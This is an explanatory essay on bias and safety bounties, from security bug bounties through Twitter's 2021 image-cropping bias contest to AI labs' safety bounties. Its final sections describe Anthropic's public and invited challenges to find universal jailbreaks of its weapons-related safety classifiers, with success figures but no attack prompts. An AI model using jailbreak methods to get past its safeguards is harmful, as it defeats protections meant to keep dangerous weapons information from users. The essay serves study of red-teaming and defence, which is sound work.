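# Bias and safety bounties: paying outsiders to test AI developers' claims

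## The 2020 proposal and the security practice it copied

A bias bounty is a reward for outsiders who show that an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats some groups of people unfairly or works less well for them. A safety bounty is a reward for outsiders who show that an AI system can cause harm or that its safeguards fail, even if they have found no ordinary security flaw. Both ideas come from computer security, where many companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting software security flaws to the organisation responsible.

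In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers try both bias and safety bounties. Its 59 authors, who came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, hoped bounties would help outsiders check what companies say about their systems, as well as lead to repairs. Twitter held a public bias contest the following year, and AI labs later set up safety bounties. Whether a bounty can help an outsider judge a claim, or only helps the company find and fix faults, depends a good deal on how security bounties work.

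### How a bug bounty works

A company first publishes rules that state which systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for, known as the scope, and usually include a table of rewards. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's tables, which list a maximum reward for each type of flaw and tier of severity. Google's reviewers then decide the actual sum, with bonuses and penalties for things like the quality of the report. The rules normally also include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test the system in good faith and within the rules. Without one, a tester may break anti-hacking laws. According to Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, Katie Moussouris, who helped create the bounty programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon, persuaded Microsoft to make such a promise after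 she joined in 2007.

A researcher who finds a flaw sends the company a private report, with steps for reproducing it. The report then goes through triage, in which reports are sorted, checked and graded. Many companies hand some of this work to a platform such as HackerOne, which connects them with researchers. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* gives typical times of two to four business days for triage, a further four to ten days for the company's own review, and about two weeks from submission to payment. The company pays only if the flaw is in scope, reproducible and not already known to the company. Researchers therefore compete to report a flaw first. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) point out in *Merchants of vulnerabilities* that the first valid reporter receives the whole bounty, so the company pays for results rather than time worked. Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries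 in 2023, but Wang and colleagues note that most reports to its programmes do not lead to any bug for a product team to fix.

After payment, or sometimes before it, the company develops and tests a repair. Publication comes last, if at all. Under the usual arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time. In practice the company has most of the say over that time. HackerOne offers its customers three settings. Under the most open one, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if the company neither approves nor refuses a request to disclose it. Under the second, the report stays private until the company agrees, and under the third nobody may publish anything. Researchers need the company's approval even for a report that it has closed as a duplicate or as not applicable. The company therefore largely decides what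 the public can read about its programme.

A finder who rejects these terms could publish the flaw at once, which warns users and attackers together, or sell it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016), like similar work, treats bounties as competition for the black market. It argues that bounty programmes can win business by making a sale simpler and less uncertain. With a bounty, the buyer is legitimate and the finder can take public credit. Some companies also penalise finders who approach other buyers. GitHub, which hosts software code, refuses to pay for any flaw that the finder disclosed to a third party first.

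Gal-Or and colleagues model a bug bounty as a race between ethical and malicious hackers. In their model, a higher bounty draws more effort from ethical hackers and makes them more likely to find a severe flaw first. Private reporting also lowers the vendor's expected cost from uncoordinated publication. They caution that users may fare less well, since they can remain exposed to a flaw without knowing about it while the vendor fixes it.

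There is decent evidence that higher rewards influence which bugs researchers look for. In July 2024 Google raised its top rewards by up to 200%, having barely changed them since 2013. Over the next six months the affected programmes received about 13 more bugs a month than before, a rise of roughly 37%. Wang and colleagues found no definitive statistical evidence that the higher pay caused the rise in the total. But high-value bugs did increase, as experienced researchers moved towards them and a few very productive newcomers joined. The number of newcomers did not grow, which suggests that Google was competing for people who already knew how to find security bugs. An AI developer offering the first bounty for bias would have had no comparable group of experienced people to draw on.

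### Two articles from 2018

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) traces the idea of paying for reports of AI bias to two articles from 2018. Amit Elazari Bar On, then a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, wrote the earlier one, *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, which the technology site Motherboard published that May. She started from the legal risk to people who audit algorithms from outside. They often have to create fake accounts or copy data from websites in bulk, and US anti-hacking law can make them liable for it. Security researchers faced the same law, but companies had used contracts to invite them to test their systems. She wanted companies to do the same for "bias bugs", with money, recognition and legal protection for anyone who reported one, including ordinary users.

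She thought it would take years. A massive data breach is expensive for a company, but in 2018 a biased algorithm usually was not, so companies had much less reason to pay. She suggested starting with programmes that offered no reward, or with a handful of invited testers.

JB Rubinovitz published *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI* on 1 August 2018. The post described a pattern in which companies released biased systems, somebody noticed, and the only consequences were bad press and perhaps an apology to the people affected. Large companies could do better by building on their existing bug bounty programs, which had paid out $880,000 at Facebook in 2017 and $3 million at Google in 2016. Rubinovitz expected many false reports and some reluctance to hire the staff to sort them. The post discussed both voluntary adoption and a government mandate, which would be easiest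 to impose on software that governments themselves use.

Elazari Bar On wanted a market "free from capture and corporate corruption", whereas Rubinovitz assumed that each company would decide what counts as bias, in line with the values it wants to project. Who sets the definition matters less for security flaws, because a tester who can read a stranger's messages has already shown that something is wrong. Bias is more open to argument, and a company that defines it also judges reports against its own definition. The company admits to falling short of its own standard when it pays for a report, and if it rejects one, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the report was poor or the standard was narrow.

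Rubinovitz's stated aims were faster correction and some pay for the people who do the work of complaining. A company could meet both without enabling outsiders to check its claims. Checking claims became an aim in 2020, in the report that Rubinovitz co-wrote.

### From finding faults to checking claims

The 2020 report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Brundage and colleagues complained that dozens of organisations had published non-binding ethical principles for AI, and that outsiders had few ways to check whether a developer followed them. They compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, technologies and institutions that support airline safety rather than on a manufacturer's publicity about its importance.

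The report therefore centres on verifiable claims, which it defines as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. This standard is looser than formal verification in computer science, which requires a mathematical proof. Here, evidence need only make the claim more or less probable. One example is the claim that a system's decisions show statistical parity across demographic groups, meaning roughly that each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. Someone with the right data could test that. Many of developers' statements are too vague to test, as the report acknowledges, at least with the information companies make public.

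"Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" (2020) recommends ten mechanisms, the third of which is bias and safety bounties (section 2.3). The section says that broad outside scrutiny of AI systems is rare because people with no tie to a developer have too little incentive to look for bias and safety faults and no formal process for reporting them. A bounty would provide both. More people would then examine the system, and somebody would be more likely to confirm or refute a claim about it.

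One reproducible counterexample is enough to refute a developer's claim that its system never does a certain thing. Confirming the claim is harder, because the evidence has to come from people searching and finding nothing. The strength of that evidence can be calculated, though section 2.3 leaves the calculation implicit. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has some flaw, and that bounty hunters would find and report the flaw, if it existed, with probability *p*. If they report nothing, the odds that the flaw exists are multiplied by 1 − *p*. The outsider's estimate drops to about 9% if *p* is 0.9, but only to about 47% if *p* is 0.1. To interpret a lack of reports, an outsider therefore needs some idea of how many competent people looked and how much of the system they could reach, and needs to know that any finding would have been made public.

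The section's main example is a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors, which found racial bias in a widely used health algorithm that affected millions of patients. Brundage and colleagues cite it to show that finding some biases takes substantial analysis and resources. Other cases had surfaced when customers complained on social media or to the press, as with the 2019 allegations that the Apple Card discriminated by sex. Brundage and colleagues thought users might go to the company first if companies were more open about possible faults and paid for reports of them.

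The health example is a good argument for paying people but a weaker one for bounties, because a team may have to do months of work and obtain a large body of records before it knows whether it will be paid.

Section 2.3 names two safety properties that bounty hunters might test. Safe exploration is a system's ability to avoid doing damage while it learns by trial and error. Robustness to distributional shift is the ability to keep working properly when conditions differ from those in the training data. Better measures of such properties would make bounty programmes easier to compare, though the authors also wanted a way to report problems that no existing measure captures.

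The report presents bounties alongside three other institutional mechanisms: third-party audits, red teams and incident sharing. An auditor gets privileged access to private information and can testify that a claim is true, whereas a bounty hunter usually works without that access and earns money only by finding a fault. A red team looks for flaws by acting as an attacker. The developer picks its members, usually from its own staff, while a public bounty is open to people the developer doesn't know. In incident sharing, developers publish cases in which their systems misbehaved, which spreads knowledge of known failures, while a bounty pays for the discovery of new ones.

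### Design issues and caveats

Section 2.3 lists six issues for anyone who sets up such a programme, and credits Rubinovitz's post for them:

- setting rates of pay for problems of different scale and severity;
- deciding how to invite and evaluate submissions;
- disclosing what people find in good time;
- designing suitable ways to report bias and safety problems in systems already in use;
- handling the reports and deploying fixes;
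- avoiding perverse incentives.

Security programmes had working solutions to several of these issues. For example, vendors can grade a flaw using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale from 0 to 10. Brundage and colleagues offer no equivalent for bias or safety, where they considered even the benchmarks immature. The list also omits access, which is odd given the Obermeyer example. A developer could resolve all six issues and still let bounty hunters examine only what the public can see of the system.

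*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges that the analogy with security has limits. Security researchers had developed norms, though not a consensus, for handling a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. A common one is to give the vendor a fixed period to respond before going public. AI had no comparable norms. Some faults in an AI system also have no ready fix. The paper suggests that a developer might pay for information about them anyway, because accurate documentation is useful to the people who rely on the system. It adds that the response needs more care when a model is already widely used in products.

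Brundage and colleagues base their warning about perverse incentives on remarks Katie Moussouris made at a 2018 conference in Krakow, reported in Computer Weekly's *Bug bounties not a silver bullet, Katie Moussouris warns*. With single bounties reaching $250,000, she said, hiring managers feared that skilled staff would leave and return as bounty hunters, when companies needed them inside to prevent flaws. She also noted that Uber had capped its bounties at $10,000 but then paid $100,000 to a hacker involved in a breach of 57 million records. Other hackers could conclude that taking more data earns a larger payment. In her experience, most bounties turn up simple flaws that cheap or free tools could have caught. Brundage and colleagues add their own concern that badly specified bounties could draw people into unproductive work.

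The proposal also notes that some properties are hard to discover even with a reward on offer, and that the community of hunters might be too small to give strong assurance. In the terms used above, *p* may be low, in which case an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that the system is sound. In a footnote, the proposal adds that submissions may be private even when a developer advertises the bounty publicly, and that without explicit policies for dealing with them promptly and legitimately such programmes "will provide little assurance". The standard security arrangement, in which the company decides what becomes public, does not meet this condition by default. Another footnote accepts that going to the public is still the right course in some cases.

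OpenAI, where Brundage then worked, published the ten recommendations alongside a statement that it would look to adopt several of them, without naming which.

Twelve of the 59 authors returned to the proposal in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), published in *Science* in December 2021. They write that vendors and outside researchers began as antagonists, and that bug bounties reconciled them by paying the researchers and giving the vendors time to fix flaws before they became public. They credit the practice with more secure systems and with greater trust in companies that take a serious and continuing part in it. Knowledge of harm from AI, by contrast, still came mostly from academics and journalists with limited access and often hostile relations with the developers. The 2021 version of the proposal covers systems that a developer has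 already released.

They also add a condition that the 2020 text had left unstated. Bounties "do not shift the burden from AI developers", who should put more resources into finding and dealing with faults before release. Bounties can tempt developers to do less of this work. In the model Gal-Or and colleagues built for ordinary software, a vendor for which a bounty programme is workable has less to gain from delaying a product, so it releases earlier than it would without the programme. Gal-Or and colleagues warn against treating this as a general rule, since an earlier release makes sense for a real vendor only if it can check incoming reports and deploy safe fixes without a backlog.

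## Bias bounties, 2021 to 2025: contests, results and objections

### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter held the first public bias bounty in the summer of 2021, on the software that cropped photographs for users' timelines. The software used a saliency model, trained on recordings of people's eye movements, to predict where in an image people would look first, and cropped the picture around that point. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the software favoured his face over that of a Black colleague, and many other users ran tests. Twitter's staff found that the model tended to favour white people over Black people and women over men. They published these results in May 2021 and began to withdraw the software.

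Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, then proposed opening the model to outsiders. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the team had about four weeks to plan and run the contest. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) invited anyone with a HackerOne account to enter between 30 July and 6 August. Entrants received the saliency model and the code that turned its predictions into crops, and had to show harms beyond those Twitter had already reported. They could run the model on any images and, after a set time, publish their findings without asking Twitter. HackerOne's usual settings give companies running a program much more control.

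Each entry needed a written case for why the harm mattered, code to reproduce it, and the entrant's suggested score. Eight entries had arrived by the final evening and about four times as many by the next morning. Twitter's team had less than 48 hours to read and grade the entries before passing them to four judges, including Twitter's head of security.

Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500. He used a counterfactual method, which alters features of a face and checks how the model's prediction changes, and found a preference for faces that looked slim, young, feminine and light-skinned. Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* describes the other winning entries. The second-place entry ($1,000) found that the model almost never picked out people with white hair in group photographs.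 The third ($500) found differences between memes in English and in Arabic script. Two special prizes of $1,000 each went to an entry that found a preference for emojis with lighter skin and one that showed how padding around an image could defeat the cropping. The prizes totaled $7,000.

By then Twitter had mostly stopped using the model. A spokesperson said Twitter held the contest to bring researchers together, reward them and learn about possible harms, not to find further changes for its product. So the contest did more to inform outsiders than to fix the product, the reverse of an ordinary bug bounty. Anyone could use the published code to check a finding. But Twitter had already admitted that the model was biased, so entrants were adding to that admission rather than testing a claim the company still defended.

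### Scoring a harm

Kyra Yee, an engineer on Chowdhury's team, told Tech Brew that entries were harder to grade than security reports because people disagree about what is harmful or fair. To address this, Twitter published a rubric for scoring each harm numerically. Entrants earned base points for the type of harm, with more for stereotyping or under-representation than for economic or reputational damage. Those points were then multiplied based on the harm's severity, the number of users affected, its likelihood, and the quality of the entrant's argument and evidence.

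For the contest entry *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő ran the model on photographs of homes and household objects from families with different incomes. The model tended to favour cheap rooms but expensive objects. In a self-assessment, Verő claimed 20 points for stereotyping, 15 for erasure, 20 for under-representation and 8 for reputational harm, a base of 63. The multipliers were 1.2 for damage, 1.3 for affected users (because the bias could affect all of them), 1.3 for likelihood, 1.0 for justification and 1.5 for clarity. Verő added the multipliers to get 6.3, then multiplied 63 by 6.3 for a total of 396.9.

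Suppose another entry showed a harm of the same kind and severity, with equally good evidence, that affected only a small group. If its multiplier for affected users were 1.0 (an illustrative figure), its multipliers would add up to 6.0 and its total would be 378. It would lose by almost 19 points, or about 5%, only because the harm affected fewer people. It might lose further points on likelihood, since a harm to a small group will usually occur less often across the whole platform.

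Sasha Costanza-Chock made this objection at the time, as director of research and design at the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI. People who belong to several disadvantaged groups often suffer the worst harms from algorithms, and there may not be many of them. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, said the rubric would discourage researchers from studying biases against trans people, but thought Twitter had been "very thoughtful" about its criteria. Entrants could earn extra points by explaining how a bias would harm a community, or by covering more than one marginalised group.

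The penalty in the example is small enough for a better argument or clearer evidence to outweigh it, and one winning entry did find that the model rarely featured people in wheelchairs. It is impossible to say how much the head count affected the actual ranking, because Twitter never published the winners' scores. The Algorithmic Justice League's 2022 report *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, by Josh Kenway and co-authors, criticised this and asked for clearer definitions and some justification of the weights. Twitter's own team also had doubts about the ranking. Some members felt strongly about entries that had not scored well, so the organisers improvised honourable mentions for those entries.

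### Who chose the target, and who should run the contest

Twitter had picked a safe system to test. Users had already exposed its faults, Twitter's staff had published a study of them, the code was open and the company was withdrawing the software. The Algorithmic Justice League made all of these points, and noted that the people who first reported the problem in 2020 received no money or recognition from the contest. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that monitors automated decisions, praised the experiment but called the cropping software a "relatively unimportant algorithm". The much more important systems, which ordered users' timelines and targeted advertisements, stayed closed.

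Twitter's spokesperson said that staff were researching bias in recommendation models, the kind Kayser-Bril had in mind. But an internal study is a weaker check than a public contest, because the company decides what to look for and what to release. AlgorithmWatch's objection seems to me the most serious for anyone who hoped that bounties would make companies' claims checkable, because a company that chooses which system to open can pick one where bad findings would do it little further harm.

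Kayser-Bril also objected to the prize money, because about 25 entrants won nothing. Divided among all the entries, the pool came to a little over $200 each. Chowdhury replied in an interview by McCarty Carino (2021), *Twitter wants bounty hunters to help fix its image-cropping algorithm*. She said that people in the field usually did this work for free and should be paid, and added, "it's greater than zero, so we're proud of that."

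Another criticism concerns access. In a conference article that Kucenko and colleagues summarise, Lopez points out that entrants could submit images and get back heat maps, saliency scores and crops, but learned little about how the model worked inside. This let Twitter "claim transparency, yet not grant meaningful access". Lopez also thought Twitter gained most from the contest, because it collected knowledge from many people it did not pay and steadied its position in the debate about bias.

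Kucenko and colleagues classify the same contest as "open box", meaning that entrants got more access than the public normally does. Both descriptions are fair. Entrants can show that a model treats groups differently by running it on chosen images, as the winners did, but they can't learn from this why a company adopted the model or whether its other systems have similar faults.

The most radical objection came from a workshop at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The organisers, from the group Queer in AI, asked queer researchers to criticise bias bounties. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the workshop had two sessions, one in person and one online, with nine discussion groups of three to five people. The workshop led to a paper, *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), and several of its authors had entered Twitter's contest.

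Participants saw a conflict of interest when a company runs a bounty on its own product, and they doubted the company would have much reason to act on the results. They worried that queer people might have to reveal their identity to take part, or look at a lot of hateful material. They also noted that a bounty invites people to find faults in a system, which leaves little room to argue that the company should not have built it. *Bound by the Bounty* concludes that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them.

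That conclusion is too strong if "effective" means finding harms, because Twitter's contest found several in a week. Nine discussion groups can show what people fear about bounties, but not how bounties turn out. The argument for community ownership is stronger about who judges. A community that ran its own contest could decide what counts as harm, give small groups as much weight as it liked and publish every score. It would still need access to the system being tested. The Algorithmic Justice League distinguishes voluntary programmes, which cover only organisations that agree to take part, from adversarial ones, which accept reports about any organisation. A community could run an adversarial programme on any public product, but its members would see only what ordinary users see, and the company could ignore them.

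Chowdhury said in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* that companies often respond only to the loudest complaints, since many affected groups know nobody at the platform. She had hoped that bounties would help with this. Twitter's spokesperson hoped that future programmes would "become more community-driven", but did not say how. Kucenko and colleagues suspect that companies would see joint design as one more burden, and recommend trying it in case studies first.

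### Later contests

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and published their survey in October 2025. They found five programmes, all American. Only Twitter had invited the public to test its own AI tool.

| Programme | What entrants did | Time allowed | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Looked for harms in the company's own cropping model | 1 week | $7,000 |
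| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Built a model to label faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age | 1.5 months | $16,000 |
| US Defense Department, 2024 | Looked for bias in an open-source language model | 1.5 months | $24,000 |
| Humane Intelligence, from 2024 | Analysed data, wrote prompts and built models in three separate contests | 1.5 to 2 months each | $9,900 to $10,000 each |
| Bugcrowd, from 2024 | Looks for bias in a client's model, by invitation | Client decides | Client decides |

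Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit whose founders had run the Twitter contest, gave entrants in its first contest 15,000 images of computer-generated faces. It scored their models on accuracy, on how even that accuracy was across demographic groups, and on efficiency. A good model could help an auditor who has photographs but no demographic labels, though it would not establish whether a particular company's product was biased. The nonprofit's entry in a case collection run by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation mentions soft commitments to at least two more bounties in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues could find neither those contests nor any results from the first.

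The Defense Department's contest was the most similar to Twitter's. Members of the US public questioned a language model through a chat window and tried to get discriminatory answers in situations relevant to the department. They needed no coding experience. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" The contest tested an existing open-source model, so these findings provide little evidence about any system that the department itself had built. The department had announced two such bounties, and the survey found no information about the second.

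Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Chowdhury, planned ten contests with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The first opened in May 2024 and used data from an earlier public red-teaming event. Beginners looked for gaps in the data and wrote prompts that would produce harmful answers, while advanced entrants built a tool to predict which prompts would do so. In the second contest, with the counterterrorism company Revontulet, entrants built models to detect extremist images and then tried to fool the models. In the third, with the Indian Forest Service, the task was to propose ways to choose tree-planting sites and to write essays about fairness in that choice.

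Those contests trained people and produced tools, but apart from the prompt-writing they involved little testing of anyone's AI system, because Humane Intelligence handed out datasets rather than models. Bugcrowd, a security platform that competes with HackerOne, offers tests of real products. Its clients choose the scope, the severity scale and the rewards. Only researchers Bugcrowd trusts may take part, and an outsider may never learn that a test took place.

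### Paying for a better model

In 2022 Ira Globus-Harris, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth designed a bounty that avoids arguments between judges. It suits models whose predictions can be checked against a known answer, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. An entrant submits a rule that picks out a group of cases, together with a model that does better on that group. The organiser checks the improvement on held-out data, which entrants have not used to build their models.

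If the improvement is real, the organiser merges the two models. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that the combined system uses the new model for people in the group and the old one for everyone else. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) add that the new model need not be better overall, because the system uses it only for that group. Entrants can define groups however they like, and groups may overlap. If a later change makes results worse for an earlier group, the algorithm returns that group to the version that worked better for it.

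Total error falls by the group's share of all cases multiplied by the fall in its error rate. If a group makes up 10% of cases and its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, total error falls by 10% of ten percentage points, or one point.

This also lets the organiser cap the cost in advance. If the original model is wrong in 25% of cases and the organiser pays only for submissions that cut total error by at least one percentage point, there can be at most 25 payments, because the error rate cannot fall below zero. If the best possible model would still be wrong in 10% of cases, the limit is 15.

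The minimum brings back the problem with small groups. If a group makes up 1% of cases, the same improvement from 30% to 20% lowers total error by only 0.1 percentage points. Even a perfect model for that group would lower it by only 0.3 points and earn nothing. The organiser could reduce the minimum to 0.1 points, but it might then have to pay 250 times, and the check would be less reliable. Only 100 of 10,000 held-out records would concern the group, so the improvement would mean ten fewer mistakes. With many entrants trying many groups, someone could achieve that by luck.

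This design is useful for checking claims because a successful entry refutes any claim that the model was already as accurate as it could be for every group. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, but the company still has to provide the data. Kucenko and colleagues note that the method cannot correct for records that represent a group badly or leave out important information, although it may reveal where better data are needed. The method also would not have been much use for Twitter's contest, where harms such as stereotyping had no right answer to count mistakes against.

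Globus-Harris and co-authors tried the scheme with 83 students in 36 teams. Teams that combined their own study of the data with automated search did better than teams that used only algorithms. This gives some support for involving people, but a trial with students cannot show whether the people affected by a company's model would be willing or able to take part.

The same doubt applies to the public contests. Most of the winners Kucenko and colleagues could identify had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even in contests that required no coding. The Algorithmic Justice League had warned organisers against recruiting only computer scientists and leaving out community advocates.

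### Why so few companies followed

The UK government recommended bias bounties in its *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making*, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also recommended them. The research firm Forrester predicted that at least five large companies would introduce them in 2022, according to Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* Kucenko and colleagues found none that had done so for its own AI tool by late 2024, though they searched only in English and could have missed programmes elsewhere.

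Twitter's experience may have put other companies off. It had been unusually open, and NBC News responded with the headline "Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic, researchers find". Chowdhury wanted to make the contest a permanent programme, but Twitter never held another public one. A company that runs a bias bounty also has to pay people to sort the reports, and it may find that the only proper fix is to collect new data and start again, or to withdraw the product.

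Kayser-Bril thought the underlying reason was financial, much as Elazari Bar On had in 2018. He argued that the people a biased algorithm harms are often not the company's paying customers, and that regulators did little to enforce the rules.

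## Safety bounties at AI labs, 2023 to 2026

Seven AI companies had an extra reason to pay outsiders for reporting safety flaws, because they had promised the US government in July 2023 that they would. EPIC's *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fourth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors".

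The wording let companies instead add AI systems to their existing bug bounties, which might pay only for ordinary security flaws. The commitment also applied only to future models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released. It did not require companies to publish what bounty hunters found. A separate commitment to report on the safety testing of new models did not mention bounties.

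In April 2023, OpenAI launched a bug bounty that offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws, with Bugcrowd handling the reports (OpenAI, 2023). The programme excluded model safety. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes Bugcrowd's explanation that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". TechTarget reports one exception, for problems with a model's answers that also had a verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. Someone who got ChatGPT to give dangerous instructions could therefore expect no reward. Brundage and colleagues had suggested paying even for flaws with no ready fix. OpenAI's rule suited a programme meant to get flaws fixed, but it excluded many of the flaws that matter most for judging whether a model is safe.

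### Anthropic's search for a universal jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for many different prohibited questions. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak that defeated safeguards the company had not yet released. The bounty was by invitation only, as was a programme Anthropic was already running to reward safety reports about its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) nevertheless reported that no tech company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers.

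Anthropic would count a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. That made reports easier to grade than entries in Twitter's bias contest, where judges had to compare quite different kinds of harm, though someone still had to decide whether an answer was detailed enough to count.

The safeguards were Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first test, reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. None found a method that by itself got detailed answers to all ten questions. The prototype was impractical to deploy, though, because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to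 run.

Anthropic built a version that was cheaper to run and let the public attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic decided to pay all four a total of $55,000.

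The public challenge produced a universal jailbreak and the first test did not, but the two tests used different versions of the classifiers and different questions. The public challenge also favoured the attackers. Participants could see from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

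Anthropic published unusually full figures for the challenge, including about 3,700 hours of effort and more than 300,000 chats. Its count of 339 participants covered only those who passed the first level. The effort averaged about 11 hours per participant, compared with about 16 per active participant in the first test. Anthropic later estimated that the four who passed every level had needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, so many of the others may have stopped too early to succeed.

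In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers. The programme ran until 18 May and was again by invitation, which Anthropic said allowed it to give timely feedback. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new private programme covering its Claude Opus 4 model. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums.

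*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the top reward in Anthropic's current private programme at $35,000. Participants need relevant experience and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also runs a public security bounty, but its May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic asks people to report those by email and does not offer payment for them.

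### The bounty as evidence for a safety standard

Anthropic has also used its bounty to support a specific safety claim. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection for more capable models. At AI Safety Level 3, the safeguards must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in redacted form, argues that the company's safeguards meet this standard. Anthropic takes the standard to mean that it must identify the most likely ways a model could help someone build such a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly.

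Anthropic assumed that a would-be attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a highly effective universal jailbreak. The February challenge suggested that skilled people take a long time to find these. If one became public, Anthropic expected to learn of it from bounty hunters or by monitoring online forums, and often to fix it within one to ten days. It therefore predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly known on no more than about 10 to 20% of days.

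That prediction is the kind of verifiable claim Brundage and colleagues wanted, since outsiders can also search for public jailbreaks. But outsiders would have to agree with Anthropic on what counts as "highly effective", and Anthropic says it is often unclear whether a jailbreak has made a model's answers only slightly worse.

Private jailbreaks are harder to deal with. An attacker who finds one gains lasting help only if bounty hunters and others take much longer to find it. The argument therefore depends on enough skilled people taking part, and on rewards that compete with what they could earn by selling a jailbreak. In the May 2025 report, rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with higher rewards for jailbreaks that were more universal and gave better answers. Anthropic calculated that the top reward would pay $520 an hour if a skilled person needed 50 hours.

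The $520 figure applies only to someone who succeeds and receives the maximum. The lowest reward would pay $30 an hour for the same 50 hours, and unsuccessful testers earn nothing. In the public challenge, Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour, although some of those hours came before it had offered a prize. A skilled tester deciding whether to take part would care more about the expected pay than the $520. Anthropic said it would count active participants and watch for black-market sales, and that it might raise the rewards if jailbreaks proved worth more elsewhere.

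The safeguards report lists three limits on the evidence from these tests. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than the earlier ones testers had attacked and were tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. Some questions are also easier to jailbreak than others, and a real attacker might need answers to the easier ones. Finally, few AI systems used such classifiers at the time, and attackers would probably get better at defeating them.

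Anthropic tested the newer classifiers before release. Through the bounty and other red teaming, it found "several" methods that could extract relevant information, though most produced much worse answers than an unguarded model, and it had fixes for all of them. It did not give an exact number or say which methods came from the bounty, so readers can follow its reasoning but cannot check how much the bounty contributed.

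There is better evidence that outside reports help with repairs. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its earlier outside testing by date, then trained a classifier on variations generated from the older half. Attacks from the newer half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two for testing. However, wrongly blocked requests rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on specific test sets, such as one of advanced biology questions. Still, the result weakens the 2023 argument that safety flaws don't suit bounties because nobody can fix them directly. Retraining can fix many jailbreaks at once, though it cannot guarantee that new ones will fail.

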